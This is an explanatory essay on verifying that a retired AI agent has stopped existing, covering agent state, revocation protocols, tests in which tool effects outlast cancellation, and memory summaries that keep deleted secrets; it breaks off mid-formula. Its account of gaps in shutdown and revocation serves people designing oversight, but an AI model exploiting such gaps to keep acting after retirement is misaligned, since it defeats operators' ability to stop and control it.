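# Verifying that a decommissioned AI agent has really stopped existing

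## What would have to be gone for an AI agent to have stopped existing?

An AI agent is a language model together with the software, instructions, memory, credentials and scheduled work that let it act over time. Unlike a chatbot, which answers and waits for the next question, an agent can read an inbox, look up an order, pay a bill, hand part of the job to another agent and come back to the rest the next morning. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body, distinguishes agents by their ability to act on decisions that a model makes while it runs.

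Organisations retire agents for mostly routine reasons, such as a contract ending, a newer product replacing the old one, or a password leaking. South calls this step off-boarding, as personnel departments do for departing staff, and argues that it has to be verifiable because revoking an agent's current credentials does not complete it. A person or machine may then sign a retirement attestation, a statement that the agent is out of service or erased. What that statement can mean depends on what the agent consisted of, which is rarely one file on one computer.

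### The parts of an agent and who holds them

The most basic component is the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model turns one text into another. Most companies that run agents never have a copy of the weights, because they rent the model from a provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic, which runs it on its own machines. A company that uses an open-weight model has its own copy.

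Fine-tuning continues a model's training on the customer's examples. One common method leaves the base weights unchanged and stores the new learning in a small set of extra weights called an adapter. This separation matters when the agent is retired. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting state, points out that a fact can't be deleted from a weight matrix like a row from a database, whereas an adapter at least keeps an update within a module that can be deleted whole. With a rented model, the provider normally stores the adapter. OpenAI keeps the data of fine-tuning jobs until the customer deletes it.

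The agent's instructions would also have to be gone, including the standing text at the top of everything the model reads and the definitions of the tools it may call. These are stored in the operator's own code or in a saved configuration on the provider's platform.

Stored memory is whatever the agent carries from one run to the next, such as a folder of notes, a database, or an index of embeddings (lists of numbers that represent texts so that similar texts can be found). Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, the guide to its hosted agents, describes a memory store as a collection of text documents that outlives any single run and that several runs can share. Every change to a document leaves behind a permanent version of it, which gives the operator an audit trail but also means that correcting a note does not remove the old wording. Agents also make summaries and rules out of their notes,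 and the survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) infers that someone has to check these derived memories separately from the records behind them.

The KV cache has the shortest life of these. As a model processes text, it computes intermediate results for each token (a word or a fragment of one), and the provider saves them so the model doesn't have to reprocess the same opening text on the next request. OpenAI describes the saved contents as key-value tensors, which are arrays of numbers, not the text itself. Its retention limit for them is 24 hours. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its cloud, clears the ordinary cache within an hour of its last use and allows up to 24 hours for an extended version.

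Logs last longer, and more parties have them. The operator usually logs what its agent does, and so does the provider. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring records, which may include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days, or longer where the law requires it. According to Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative*, Anthropic requires 30 days of data storage for its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. If the agent used a tool on another company's server, that company's retention policy covers the data it received.

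Backups are scheduled copies of all this, often kept in another building or by another firm. They are meant to survive whatever happens to the original, including deletion.

Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that let the agent into other systems. One party stores them, typically in an encrypted vault, but the party that issued them, such as a bank, decides whether they still work. If the vault's owner deletes a credential, a copy elsewhere can still open the account until the issuer revokes it.

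An agent that runs on a schedule can seem to have stopped existing when it is only between runs. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* announces agents that run on a schedule hosted by Anthropic. Each run starts a new session, so no process needs to exist between runs. In Claude Tag, an Anthropic product for workplace chat, unfinished routines, memory and links to accounts remain until someone deletes them. Anthropic warns that letting the plan lapse or turning the product off does not by itself delete anything.

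Last, an agent may start sub-agents or pass tasks to agents that other organisations run. Stopping the original agent may then require intervening on each of the others. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) takes up this problem in its proposal for controlling agents through private law.

Operator controls do not always match these divisions. According to Anthropic's *Session operations*, deleting a session removes its record, events and sandbox, but leaves memory stores, credential vaults and the saved agent unchanged. A session can also show the status "idle" while a workflow it started is still open.

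Payments already made and messages already sent are not parts of the agent. Ding and colleagues class them as external commitments, consequences that the agent does not own and often cannot undo. The habits an organisation picks up from using a system are even further removed from the agent. Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, lists such leftovers, including skills that staff have lost and workflows built around a system's scores, and objects to treating withdrawal as only a technical shutdown. The objection is fair, but an attestation about files and permissions could not address it.

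### An invented example: the invoice agent

The following case is invented, and later sections return to it. A manufacturing company has an agent that compares incoming invoices with purchase orders and pays the ones that match. The agent runs on a rented model with an adapter the company trained on ten years of its own invoices. A memory database holds what the agent has learned about suppliers, for example that one always bills freight separately. A backup of that database goes to a storage firm each night. The agent uses a payment credential to make transfers, and it has a sub-agent at one supplier that looks into disputed items.

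| Part | Held by | Why it matters at retirement |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Model provider | Serves many other customers and stays in use |
| Adapter | Model provider, for the company | May carry traces of the training invoices |
| Instructions and tool definitions | The company | Needed to rebuild the agent |
| Memory database | The company | Holds the supplier notes and summaries of them |
| Nightly backup | Storage firm | Holds the same notes as of last night |
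| KV cache and provider's logs | Model provider | Outlast the agent's final request by hours or weeks |
| Payment credential | The company's vault; the bank controls its validity | Can move money |
| Sub-agent | The supplier | May still be working on a task it has accepted |

The middle column lists five organisations. The company can delete things in its own systems, but for the rest it depends on what the others do and report.

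### Retiring an agent is seldom deleting a model

The base model would remain in this example, since the provider serves the same weights to all its customers and the company has only a configuration that refers to them. On Anthropic's platform, the model is one value in the saved agent, next to the instructions, tools and skills, and a customer can override it for a single session. When a provider withdraws a model, the agents that used it can carry on with another, and the withdrawn weights may still exist, since some providers have a policy of keeping them. Retiring an agent therefore does not imply retiring its model, or the reverse.

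The invoice agent differs from a fresh copy of its model only in its agent state, which is the adapter, the instructions, the memory and anything else someone stored about it. This is often a small amount of data. Letta, a company that makes software for agents with long-term memory, has published a file format for moving them between servers. According to Letta's *AgentFile (.af)*, the file contains "all the state required to re-create the exact same agent": instructions, memory blocks, the complete message history, tool code and settings. It includes the model's name but not its weights. An operator can export the file with a single command and import it elsewhere.

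"Exact same" overstates the match. Letta's format does not yet include archival memory, the passages an agent keeps outside its immediate context, and an export replaces stored secrets with blanks. The imported agent also needs the named model to be available. Someone who stole such a file for the invoice agent would get an agent that has the supplier notes and follows the payment rules but cannot pay anyone until it has a new credential. Without the adapter, it would probably match invoices less well. A company that wanted its supplier notes gone would still have failed to delete them.

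Other designs tie an agent even less closely to a particular model. *Autonomous Agent Interchange Format (AAIF)* (van Bussel, 2026), a single-author draft specification, includes a list of preferred and fallback models in its definition of an agent. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026), a speculative design for agents that carry out a dead person's wishes, treats the model as replaceable and bases the agent's legitimacy on signed instructions. Philosophers could disagree about whether an agent with the same notes and a different model is the same agent, but an attestation can avoid the question by listing what is gone.

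### Three different claims

Suppose the company announces that its invoice agent no longer exists. A cautious reader could interpret this in at least three ways, and evidence that settles whether one is true is of little help in judging the others.

The no-action claim is that nothing can still act on the retired agent's authority. No transfer will go out on its credential, and the supplier's sub-agent will not complete anything in the company's name. The claim can be true even if the memory database remains intact on its server. The evidence has to come from the bank and the supplier, where an action would take effect, because the company's own systems don't show everything that could still happen. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a case in which a controller receives a successful cancellation, revokes the agent's token and watches its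 process exit. All three observations are correct, but a message already waiting in a queue elsewhere can still lead to a real transaction afterwards.

The erasure claim is that the known copies of the agent's state can no longer be recovered. It does not concern the agent's permissions. Supporting it requires a complete list of those copies and evidence about each medium that held one. Deletion also takes time. OpenAI, for example, removes objects of its older Assistants interface from its servers 30 days after the customer deletes them, so an erasure claim signed on the day of the request would be about a month early. The claim also needs to state what level of recovery effort it rules out, since a laboratory that has the disk may be able to read a file that an ordinary user cannot open.

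The no-copy claim is that no copy exists anywhere, known or unknown. This is probably what people imagine when they hear that an agent has "stopped existing." A list of known copies cannot support the claim because it may omit some, such as an export on a former administrator's laptop or a copy on a forgotten test server. Searching harder makes the claim more plausible but cannot establish it. Better evidence would have to show that copying was impossible, which depends on how the agent's machines worked throughout its life, not just on the day it was retired.

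The strongest of these claims does not include the rest. The no-copy claim can be true even if the no-action claim is false. If every copy of the invoice agent's state vanished tonight, a payment order it had already lodged with the bank for Friday would still go through, because a payment order is not a copy of the agent.

Working systems already separate some of these things. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent runtime built at Amazon, in which each agent is a name plus a set of records in Git, a version-control system that preserves past states of files. Retiring an agent removes its working directory and deletes its grant of authority, so that nothing can run as that agent again. If the agent has sub-agents, the runtime retires the deepest ones first. A later step, collecting, removes the inbox, the agent's own copy of its role description and its claims on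 directories. Neither step changes the log, which contains the full text of the agent's instructions, followed by the messages, the tool calls and their results. Retirement in L3M is therefore a serious attempt at the no-action claim within the runtime. But even retiring and collecting an agent falls well short of erasing it, because the log still contains much of what a rebuild would need.

Such a log is useful because an investigator who wants to establish that nothing can still act needs to know which credentials the agent received, what it delegated and to whom. But those records are themselves agent state, and an erasure claim may require destroying them. Ding and colleagues find the same conflict in designs with tamper-proof histories, which make an agent easier to audit and a deletion request harder to honour. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives priority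 to audit. Agents there are registered, active, suspended or retired, and a retired agent's records remain. A company that wants to claim both that nothing can still act and that the agent's state has been erased should at least follow L3M's order. If the manufacturer wipes the invoice agent's task history before it contacts the supplier, it may no longer know which tasks to ask about.

### What an attestation consists of

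Whichever claim it makes, an attestation needs a signer, a time, a list of the items it covers, the observations it is based on, and the assumptions under which those observations support the conclusion. Zhu and Wang's certificate for the no-action claim is unusually explicit about all of these.

At each provider, an adapter (a piece of connecting software) signs a partial certificate for its part of the system. A coordinator combines these certificates and an independent verifier checks them, so the coordinator cannot declare success on its own. The combined certificate covers the items on a manifest that the coordinator freezes when the shutdown begins. It applies as of a recorded "cut", after which nobody can issue new authority under the old grant. Requests already under way may reach a provider after the cut, so each provider also sets up its own barrier and must account for whatever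 it accepted before the barrier was in place.

The observations include proof that the barriers exist, positions in each provider's log, and counts of the tasks passed between providers, where the number sent must match the number received. Zhu and Wang assume that every route by which the old authority could reach a protected system is under this control or cautiously represented in the manifest. A provider that offers no way to query, block or time out its pending work cannot contribute a positive result. The verifier returns "quiescent" (the old authority can bring about nothing new), "not quiescent" or "indeterminate". Silence from a provider counts as indeterminate, however long it lasts.

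Everyday confirmations contain much less information. Anthropic's *Memory Stores* reference shows that when a customer deletes a memory store, the reply contains only the store's identifier and a label for the type of event. The documentation adds that the store, with all its memories and versions, is "no longer retrievable". The reply identifies the deleted store and, by implication, the party confirming the deletion, but it has no field for the time, what was observed or what was assumed. "Retrievable" most naturally refers to what a customer can fetch through the interface, so the statement doesn't rule out copies on the provider's disks or in its backups. The reply is an adequate receipt for the request, but it doesn't prove that the data was erased.

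A signature would not close that gap. *Portable Revocation Statements for Action-Bound Authorization Artifacts* (Schrock, 2026) proposes a signed statement that a particular authorisation is revoked, which anyone can check offline. The signature shows who made the statement and that nobody has altered it since, but whether the statement is true depends on what the signer could observe.

The list of items is best started when the agent is created. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends a register that records, among other things, each agent's owner, model, memory stores, retrieval sources and right to create sub-agents. An operator with such a register has most of a manifest ready when the agent is retired, but the fields the paper names do not include backups or caches. A manager at the manufacturing company could sign in good faith that every item in the register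 was gone while last night's backup was still at the storage firm.

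## Can a retired agent still act?

Zhu and Wang describe a shutdown in which the cancellation is acknowledged, the token is revoked and the process exits, but a message in a queue still leads to a transaction.

Before the shutdown, the agent makes a reservation with a provider, such as a hold on money, and puts a message into a durable queue, which keeps messages until a worker handles them. The queue accepts the message before the operator cancels anything. A worker on another machine then picks up the message and turns the hold into a payment, without any system malfunctioning.

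| What the operator sees | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation acknowledged | A task system accepted the request or tried to carry it out | Whether the underlying work, its sub-tasks or its messages can still take effect |
| Process gone | One program has ended | Whether its authority had already passed into queues, schedules or other firms' systems |
| Token revoked | The issuer no longer accepts that token | Tokens derived from it, cached permissions, requests already accepted |
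| One provider reports nothing pending | That provider's own list is empty | Messages travelling between providers |

MCP and A2A, two protocols that connect agents to tools and to other agents, are deliberately designed to treat a cancellation as a request that the other side will try to honour. They can't guarantee an immediate stop because remote work may already be impossible to undo.

### Late effects in working software

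Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested the stop controls of six open-source frameworks for building agents, including LangGraph, CrewAI and the OpenAI Agents SDK. Each test was a minimal program without a language model, so that only the stop control varied. In the cancellation test, the caller cancels a run while a tool is in the middle of a job. The control fails if the tool's effect still occurs after the caller sees that the run has been cancelled.

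All six frameworks failed in at least one configuration, and the outcome depended on details that an operator would seldom know. In three of the Python frameworks, asynchronous tools stopped cleanly, but tools running on a separate worker thread continued. In the JavaScript version of LangGraph, even asynchronous tools continued. Timeouts were also unreliable. In three frameworks, a tool's action took effect after the framework had reported a timeout, and CrewAI reported the timeout only once the late work had finished. The OpenAI Agents SDK did not allow its built-in timeout on a tool that it could not interrupt, which suggests that frameworks can avoid the problem.

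These programs show that late effects can happen but don't measure how often they do. Khan also collected 13 public bug reports of related failures. Two involve cancellation, and in one of them a LlamaIndex workflow ran to completion after its user had cancelled it. The damage from one such failure is normally limited to a single action already under way, which matters little for a web search but a lot for a bank transfer.

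Khan's remedy is to route every effect through a gate outside the framework. In a test of approval controls with live models, an action went ahead in 215 of 1,200 runs while the agent was supposedly waiting for a human decision. With the gate in place, this happened in none of the 1,200. The gate works only if no tool can bypass it.

Late effects also occur on the provider's side. In *When Does Authorization End?*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) paused requests between the permission check and the effect, withdrew the permission, waited for the system to confirm the withdrawal, and then released the requests. In Kubernetes, which runs programs across many machines, a new request failed as it should, but the earlier one still saved its object in 30 of 30 trials. In the messaging system NATS, a purge brought every counter of pending messages to zero, but an application that had already received one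 of the messages still acted on it, again in 30 of 30 trials. An empty queue is therefore poor evidence that the work from it has ended, though these figures don't estimate how common the problem is, because the experimenter chose when to pause the requests.

The experiment on Kafka, another messaging system, also showed that the first repair was inadequate. Santos-Grueiro had expected that waiting until every server had applied the new permissions would be enough, but a request that had passed its check earlier still wrote its record. The analysis of the permission lists was correct but did not cover the write itself. A second repair also waited for such requests to finish. It eliminated the late writes but reduced throughput by 15 to 19 percent in the test setup. Santos-Grueiro concludes that authorisation ends only when nobody can issue anything new under a grant and nothing issued earlier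 can still cause an effect that the application would reject.

A revoked permission can also survive as a copy. A tool gateway, a server that checks an agent's permission before passing its call to a tool, may keep a local copy to save time. In *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) follow a revocation through six stages. The issuer records it and queues it for sending, a receiver acknowledges it and stores it, every gateway enforces it, and finally no forbidden effect occurs. They set up eight gateways served by two receivers and cut the link between one receiver and its four gateways. That receiver still acknowledged and stored the revocation, but its gateways let through all 112 calls they received, out of 225 in total. Each of the 112 calls created a real file or database entry.

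The result was the same in all 60 repetitions. The share was about half because the experiment sent half of the calls to those gateways. A further run used an agent that chose each step itself after seeing the result of the last one. When all the gateways enforced the revocation, they denied all 31 calls the agent attempted afterwards. With the link cut, the agent got 344 calls through and caused 145 effects.

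### Shutting down one authority

Zhu and Wang call the condition that an operator needs *authorisation quiescence*. It applies to one root, meaning one original grant of authority, such as the manufacturer's permission for its invoice agent to pay suppliers. The root is quiescent when no protected system will accept anything new on the strength of it, and when each relevant earlier acceptance has a receipt. Other work can continue. (Santos-Grueiro uses "quiescence" more strictly, for all of the work coming to a stop.)

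The protocol's cut is a single entry in a durable ledger. It retires the current version of the grant and, in the same step, freezes the manifest and the list of messages already sent under that version. Work already authorized under that version can continue until it reaches a provider's barrier.

Each system that can carry out the agent's requests, such as a bank's payment interface, installs its barrier once it has verified the cut. It then refuses any later request made under the old authority. For a request that it accepted before the barrier, it issues a receipt identifying the request, the authority behind it and its position in the provider's log. The order of events in that log determines whether a request came before the barrier, so the protocol never has to compare sequence numbers between providers or establish whether something at the bank happened before something at the supplier.

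Messages in transit must be tracked separately. One provider may report an empty outbox just before it sends a message, and another may report an empty inbox just before the message arrives. Both reports are true, but neither includes the message. The protocol therefore gives each handover a unique identifier and requires it to end in exactly one of three ways: the recipient accepts it into work that the manifest covers, a barrier rejects it, or it expires under an enforced deadline. The check compares identifiers rather than totals, because the totals could still match if one message were lost and another duplicated.

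Each adapter's signed local report also lists what is still open and what the adapter could not determine. All the evidence behind the report must be in the log before the report is signed. When the coordinator combines the reports, it ignores duplicates but treats two different reports for the same entry as a conflict that no later message can erase.

The verifier first looks for obstacles to quiescence. It returns "not quiescent" if any report shows a live task, an unmatched message or an effect accepted too late, even if other providers have not yet answered. If it finds none of these but a report is missing, out of date or contradictory, it returns "indeterminate". It returns "quiescent" only if the reports are complete, the barriers work and every message has a final outcome.

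Even after an agent is certified "quiescent", money can still move. Zhu and Wang treat an effect as committed at the last point where anyone checks its authorisation. If the bank accepted a payment for Friday before it installed the barrier, and will not check again, the certificate records the payment as already committed and the money leaves on Friday. The certificate is therefore weaker than the no-action claim. A company that wants to make that claim has to cancel such orders separately, and should list any it can't cancel.

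### Agents that work for more than one principal

The simplest shutdown would disable everything the retired agent ever delegated to. But a sub-agent may have other employers. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, draw delegation as a graph, with an arrow from each party to the agent that it authorised. An agent keeps its authority as long as at least one unbroken path of arrows leads to it from a trusted starting point. Removing the arrow *e* from the graph *G* should then take authority away from exactly this set of agents:

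reach(*G*) − reach(*G* − *e*)

Withdrawing an authorisation should disable the agents that had a path of authority before the withdrawal and have none after it. Suppose agents A and B have both authorised agent C. If A withdraws its authorisation, C should keep working for B, so a rule that disables every agent downstream of the withdrawn authorisation would wrongly stop C. A rule limited to one company's register could miss an agent at another company whose only authority came through the withdrawn authorisation. If A and B withdraw at the same time, C should stop, but software that checks each withdrawal separately would find the other path still in place and leave C running.

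Liu and colleagues replayed 500 recorded runs of LangGraph workflows. The signed evidence passed verification in all 500. In 320 cases, the simpler rule would have disabled a shared agent that had another source of authority, and their method kept the agent enabled in all of them. The method determines which agents should keep authority, but it does not deal with tasks that an agent has already sent out.

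For those tasks, Zhu and Wang add a rule for switching grants. A task that relied on the retired grant may continue only if a different, current grant is sufficient for it, and the provider must record the switch in a single step that leaves the task unaltered. A task that needed two grants together ends when it loses either one. Without this rule, a shared agent could keep using retired authority merely because it had other authority it could have used.

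### How far the tests go

A proof and a small test suite support the protocol. According to the proof, the verifier can't return a false "quiescent" if the manifest is complete, the logs are accurate and the barriers work. The tests check whether an actual program behaves this way.

In its main comparison, a worker process starts a job, receives a cancellation, acknowledges it and then presents the job's effect to a protected receiver. Only the intervention changes between cases. With cancellation alone, the receiver accepted the late effect in 2 of 2 cases. With a cut but no barrier, it accepted the effect in 1 of 1. With both a cut and a barrier, it rejected the effect in 2 of 2. The barrier also held after a restart, and against a second process that had opened the ledger before the cut and still had the old state in memory.

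All 17 cases in the suite gave the expected result, including two with missing evidence, which were expected to be indeterminate. A separately written checker agreed on all 17. Zhu and Wang then altered the recorded traces in 44 ways, recalculating the checksums each time so that they would not reveal the tampering. The checker rejected all 44 altered traces because it reconstructed the events and found them inconsistent.

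The tests involved no real outside provider. The effects were inert records on one machine, and labels such as "MCP" in the test cases stand for types of system. The suite provides good evidence that the barrier, not the cancellation, stops a late effect. It wasn't designed to test whether a bank or a cloud company could build an adapter that meets the protocol's conditions.

Moon Lee's technical note *From Revocation to Closure* (RISU Institute, 2026) deals specifically with agent decommissioning. As Zhu and Wang describe it, Lee's framework of bounded agent closure organises the evidence by authority, execution, commitment and operational state. A verifier then checks that evidence against a specification, declared in advance, of what counts as closed. Like an auditor, the verifier can expose a gap in the evidence, but it doesn't collect the evidence or shut anything down. Zhu and Wang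 present their protocol as a way to produce evidence that such a verifier could examine.

### A provider that reveals too little

Zhu and Wang prove that a verifier can't be both sound and complete if one provider offers neither a list of its pending work nor a barrier. A verifier is sound if it reports "quiescent" only when that is true, and complete if it reports "quiescent" whenever that is true.

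The proof compares two worlds. In world 0, the provider holds nothing that depends on the retired authority. In world 1, it holds one delayed callback (an instruction to act later) that still has the authority to cause a protected effect. Everything outside the provider is the same in both worlds, and nothing the provider reveals depends on whether the callback exists, so the verifier receives the same evidence in both.

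Because the evidence is identical, a verifier that follows fixed rules must return the same verdict in both worlds. "Quiescent" would be wrong in world 1, and any other verdict would fail to certify world 0, where the authority really has ended. Adding chance to the procedure doesn't help. The same evidence produces the same probabilities, so a verifier that returns "quiescent" 90 percent of the time in world 0 does the same in world 1. More computing power or a cleverer method wouldn't change this, so the only sound verdict is "indeterminate".

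Waiting is no solution unless something limits the delay. If the callback is due in five weeks, both worlds produce a month of silence.

The argument does not imply that a callback exists, or even that one is likely. An operator may have good reasons to trust the provider. But because the evidence is equally probable in both worlds, Bayes' rule leaves the odds where they were:

P(world 1 | evidence) / P(world 0 | evidence) = P(world 1) / P(world 0)

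Any confidence that the agent's authority has ended comes from the operator's existing beliefs about the provider, and a certificate shouldn't present those beliefs as something the shutdown established.

Liu and colleagues use the same reasoning in their gateway study. A run in which every gateway enforces the revocation and a run in which one gateway misses it can have identical records until the receivers store the message, so no rule based only on those records can tell the runs apart. A verifier needs new information, such as a complete list of pending work. A barrier instead makes the callback harmless, so nobody needs to know whether it exists.

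### Authority that lapses by itself

An expiry date limits the delay without any cooperation from the agent. Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, designed one for agents that start sub-agents. The parent agent signs a short message, called a heartbeat, every few seconds. A sub-agent has to include a recent heartbeat each time it authenticates. The receiving system checks the signature with a key that it already has and checks the age against its own clock, so it needn't contact anyone. When the parent stops, so do the heartbeats, and its sub-agents lose access even if nobody can reach them. The longest time *W* that a sub-agent's access can outlast its parent is

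*W* ≤ *W*max + Δ*h* + ε

where *W*max is the greatest age that the receiver tolerates, Δ*h* is the interval between heartbeats and ε is the disagreement between clocks. With the recommended interval of ten seconds, Deochake puts the worst case at 40 seconds. OAuth tokens, which many web services use, can stay valid for an hour, or 90 times as long. In a test with 49 agents on four levels, access ended within the predicted time throughout.

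However, a network failure has the same effect as a shutdown, so healthy sub-agents can lose access as well. The limit also fails if someone steals the parent's signing key, because the thief can then produce valid heartbeats. A heartbeat governs the next request but does not affect one that a provider has already accepted. Zhu and Wang raise the same point about Santos-Grueiro's *Lingering Authority* (2026), in which a coding agent's temporary permission ends when its purpose does and the system rejects later attempts to reuse it. A call already under way then needs another check just before it takes effect.

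Expiry and revocation may also leave the agent's account in place. South distinguishes revocation, which ends an active session, from deprovisioning, which permanently removes the identity and everything it was entitled to. If the manufacturer revokes the invoice agent's token but keeps its account at the bank, a forgotten renewal job might obtain another token. The account's records can remain, as they do in the "retired" state of *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*.

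### The invoice agent's sub-agent

Suppose the manufacturer retires its invoice agent on a Monday. The week before, the agent had placed a hold at the bank for a disputed freight charge and asked the sub-agent at the supplier to check it. If the charge is correct, the sub-agent sends a confirmation and the bank releases the money. That confirmation is already waiting in a queue on Monday when the supplier's system acknowledges the cancellation, the manufacturer revokes the payment credential and the agent's process exits.

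Under Zhu and Wang's protocol, the manufacturer would record the cut and list the bank and the supplier in the manifest. A confirmation that reached the bank after its barrier could no longer release the hold under the old authority. If it arrived before the barrier, the bank would issue a receipt and the payment would stand. This handles the payment, provided every payment route passes through the barrier, including any that uses a separate credential given to the sub-agent.

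The supplier is harder to check because the sub-agent may be able to carry out tasks there in the manufacturer's name that never reach the bank, such as agreeing to a revised price. If the supplier can list these tasks and block them, it can sign a local report. If it only acknowledges the cancellation, the manufacturer can't tell whether a task remains, and the verdict for the whole manifest is indeterminate. The manufacturer could still sign a narrower statement that no new payment can go out under the retired authority, and name the supplier as unresolved.

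The retirement should not necessarily stop the sub-agent either. If the supplier also uses the sub-agent for its own accounts, the sub-agent may continue to investigate the freight charge on the supplier's authority once the supplier has recorded the change. It could not release the manufacturer's money on that authority alone, because the payment also needed the manufacturer's permission.

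## What survives when an agent's memory is deleted?

Even if the bank and the supplier both confirm that nothing can act for the retired invoice agent any more, its notes about suppliers may still exist. The manufacturer may also want to claim that these notes are gone. They are harder to delete than ordinary business records because the agent wrote most of them itself, from things it had read earlier.

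### How an agent's memory grows

Most memory software runs the same loop. When new messages arrive, the software searches its store for related memories and shows them to the model along with the messages. The model then writes new memories, such as a fact ("this supplier bills freight separately") or a summary of the session. The software stores these and shows some of them to the model the next time it writes. In *Forget the Lineage*, Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026) ran this loop over five long conversations containing 2,795 messages, and the model produced 967 memories. On average, 167 messages could have influenced each memory, either directly or through an earlier summary.

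Ameur and colleagues give the example of a user, Alice, who tells her assistant her new door code. That evening the agent writes a summary and a separate fact, both of which include the code. A week later it writes a profile entry based on the summary. If Alice then deletes her message, the code is still in all three. To find out how often models copy details like this, the researchers planted 35 secrets in conversations. A small model copied 14 of them word for word into its own memories. A larger one, working through ten conversations, copied 60 of 71.

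Information a user has tried to delete can also remain in chat histories, even without a separate memory store. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) gives examples from three commercial chatbots. After a user asked ChatGPT to forget a fact, it repeated the fact in the next exchange. In Copilot, the user removed a fact from "Saved memories" and Copilot said it would not retain it, but a later reply referred to the fact because it was still in the chat history. Gemini lets users delete individual prompts, but the replies to those prompts can still reveal the information. These are single demonstrations, so they don't establish how often this happens.

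Ohrimenko proposes a strict definition of what a deletion has to cover. A message *m* taints a reply if *m* was in the text that the model read when it wrote the reply, or if *m* tainted something else in that text. The set of everything to delete is then

Dep(*m*) = {*m*} ∪ Dep(*m*′) for every reply *m*′ written with *m* in view

The definition is recursive, so it includes indirect influence through any number of earlier messages. This means a short context window doesn't necessarily make a model forget. Suppose a model sees only the five most recent messages, and the user mentions living in Paris in message 1. When the model writes message 8, it can no longer see message 1. But it can still see message 4, which it wrote with message 1 in view, so message 8 may still depend on the user's mention of Paris.

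This rule will delete some replies that contain no trace of the fact. Ohrimenko found no good setting for the main alternative, which is to search for messages that resemble the fact and delete those. A search strict enough to spare unrelated messages missed indirect references. With a search loose enough to catch those references, the model could answer only 25.8 percent of questions about facts the user wanted to keep.

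A system that records which messages went into each reply did much better. In a test with 100 invented people, two OpenAI models with ordinary chat memory still correctly answered 96 and 98.5 percent of questions about a fact after the user had asked them to remove it. With this record, the figure was 2.5 percent, close to the 1 to 1.7 percent that the models got right with no memory. The record doesn't account for all of the improvement, because the system also showed the model at most five past messages at a time, which kept dependency chains short.

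### Comparison with an agent that never knew

An agent that produces a secret after the secret has been deleted might have guessed it. *AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) rules this out by testing agents in pairs. One agent receives a message containing an invented code, its software builds a summary, and the benchmark then deletes the original message. The other agent goes through the same steps with a neutral message instead. Both have the same model and background records, so any difference in how often they produce the code must come from the deleted message.

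The main test used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, and a single direct question of the form "What is my access code?" The exposed agents gave the exact code in 68 percent of 200 cases, and in 64 percent of another 200 with unfamiliar wording and vocabulary. The agents that had not seen the code never produced it. When the memory held only original messages and no summaries, deleting the message brought recovery to zero, so the deletion worked and the code had survived in the summary.

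The result is less surprising given that the benchmark's "summaries" just join the original messages together, and the model sees the whole memory when it answers. A second experiment is more informative because no complete copy of the secret code survived. Each code had three parts (a region, a word and a number), which the memory stored as separate, labelled entries along with the public rule for combining them. Saleh and colleagues checked 1,248 memory states and found the full code in none of them. Three models still reconstructed it in 62 to 99 percent of cases, depending on the model and the test set.

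When the number was also missing, no model could reconstruct the full code, but the models still gave the region and the word in most cases. An auditor who counted only complete recoveries would have reported no leak.

Recovery fell to zero when the software removed every summary that listed the deleted message as a source and rebuilt those summaries from the remaining messages. This worked because the benchmark keeps a perfect record of what went into each summary, and Saleh and colleagues call the result an idealised upper bound. Real systems seldom have such records. Ding and colleagues found that 153 of the 435 works in their survey deal with provenance (where stored information came from), but mostly as a log for later accountability. Few keep it in a form that software could use to find and delete whatever was derived from a given item. Coverage was weakest for memories that condense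 several others, where deletion most needs a record of sources.

### How much a summary keeps

How much of a secret survives deletion depends heavily on how the agent summarises. In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measure what survives with a Forgetting Residue Score. They plant random strings in a user's chat history, carry out a deletion, then try to recover the strings with direct questions, indirect questions and a prompt that imitates a developer's debugging command. The score is the share of strings they recover. They calculate it separately for the original messages and the summaries, and report the worse of the two.

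When the agent stored key facts extracted from its conversations, deleting only the original messages left a residue of 21 percent with Google's Gemma 3 12B and 22 percent with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Gemma's residue was the same with no deletion. Chen and colleagues then tried three ways of treating the summaries as well: rewriting them from the cleaned messages, removing the secret from every layer, and replacing it with a redaction mark. All three reduced the residue to zero. The deletion tests used only 50 chat histories, so the 21 and 22 percent figures are rough.

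It is also probably too low for the kind of information a company would worry about. The residue was small because the model had already left most of the random strings out of its summaries, but a summary is meant to keep useful facts, such as how a supplier bills for freight. In the same experiments, summarising made the models noticeably worse at recalling exact strings but hardly affected their recall of facts they could paraphrase.

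### Deleting a memory while the agent is running

An agent in the middle of a job has copied information from its memory store into other places. It may have written a plan, summarised earlier parts of the session to save space, or prepared a tool call. The KV cache also holds the model's intermediate results for everything it has processed so far.

Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting Without Restarting*, propose a standard for forgetting in this situation: the agent must behave like a twin that went through the same session but never saw the item. They describe a session as a series of steps. At each step *t*, the agent reads something new, *o*ₜ, and its state changes from *R*ₜ₋₁ to *R*ₜ:

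*R*ₜ = *F*(*R*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ)

If the item first appears at step τ, the agent and its twin are in identical states up to step τ − 1, so the operator can keep everything up to that point. From step τ onwards, every state may depend on the item. Nobody can subtract its influence without knowing exactly how the model used each word, so the operator has to go back to the last clean state and run the later steps again without the item. If the session has *T* steps in total, this takes

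*T* − τ + 1

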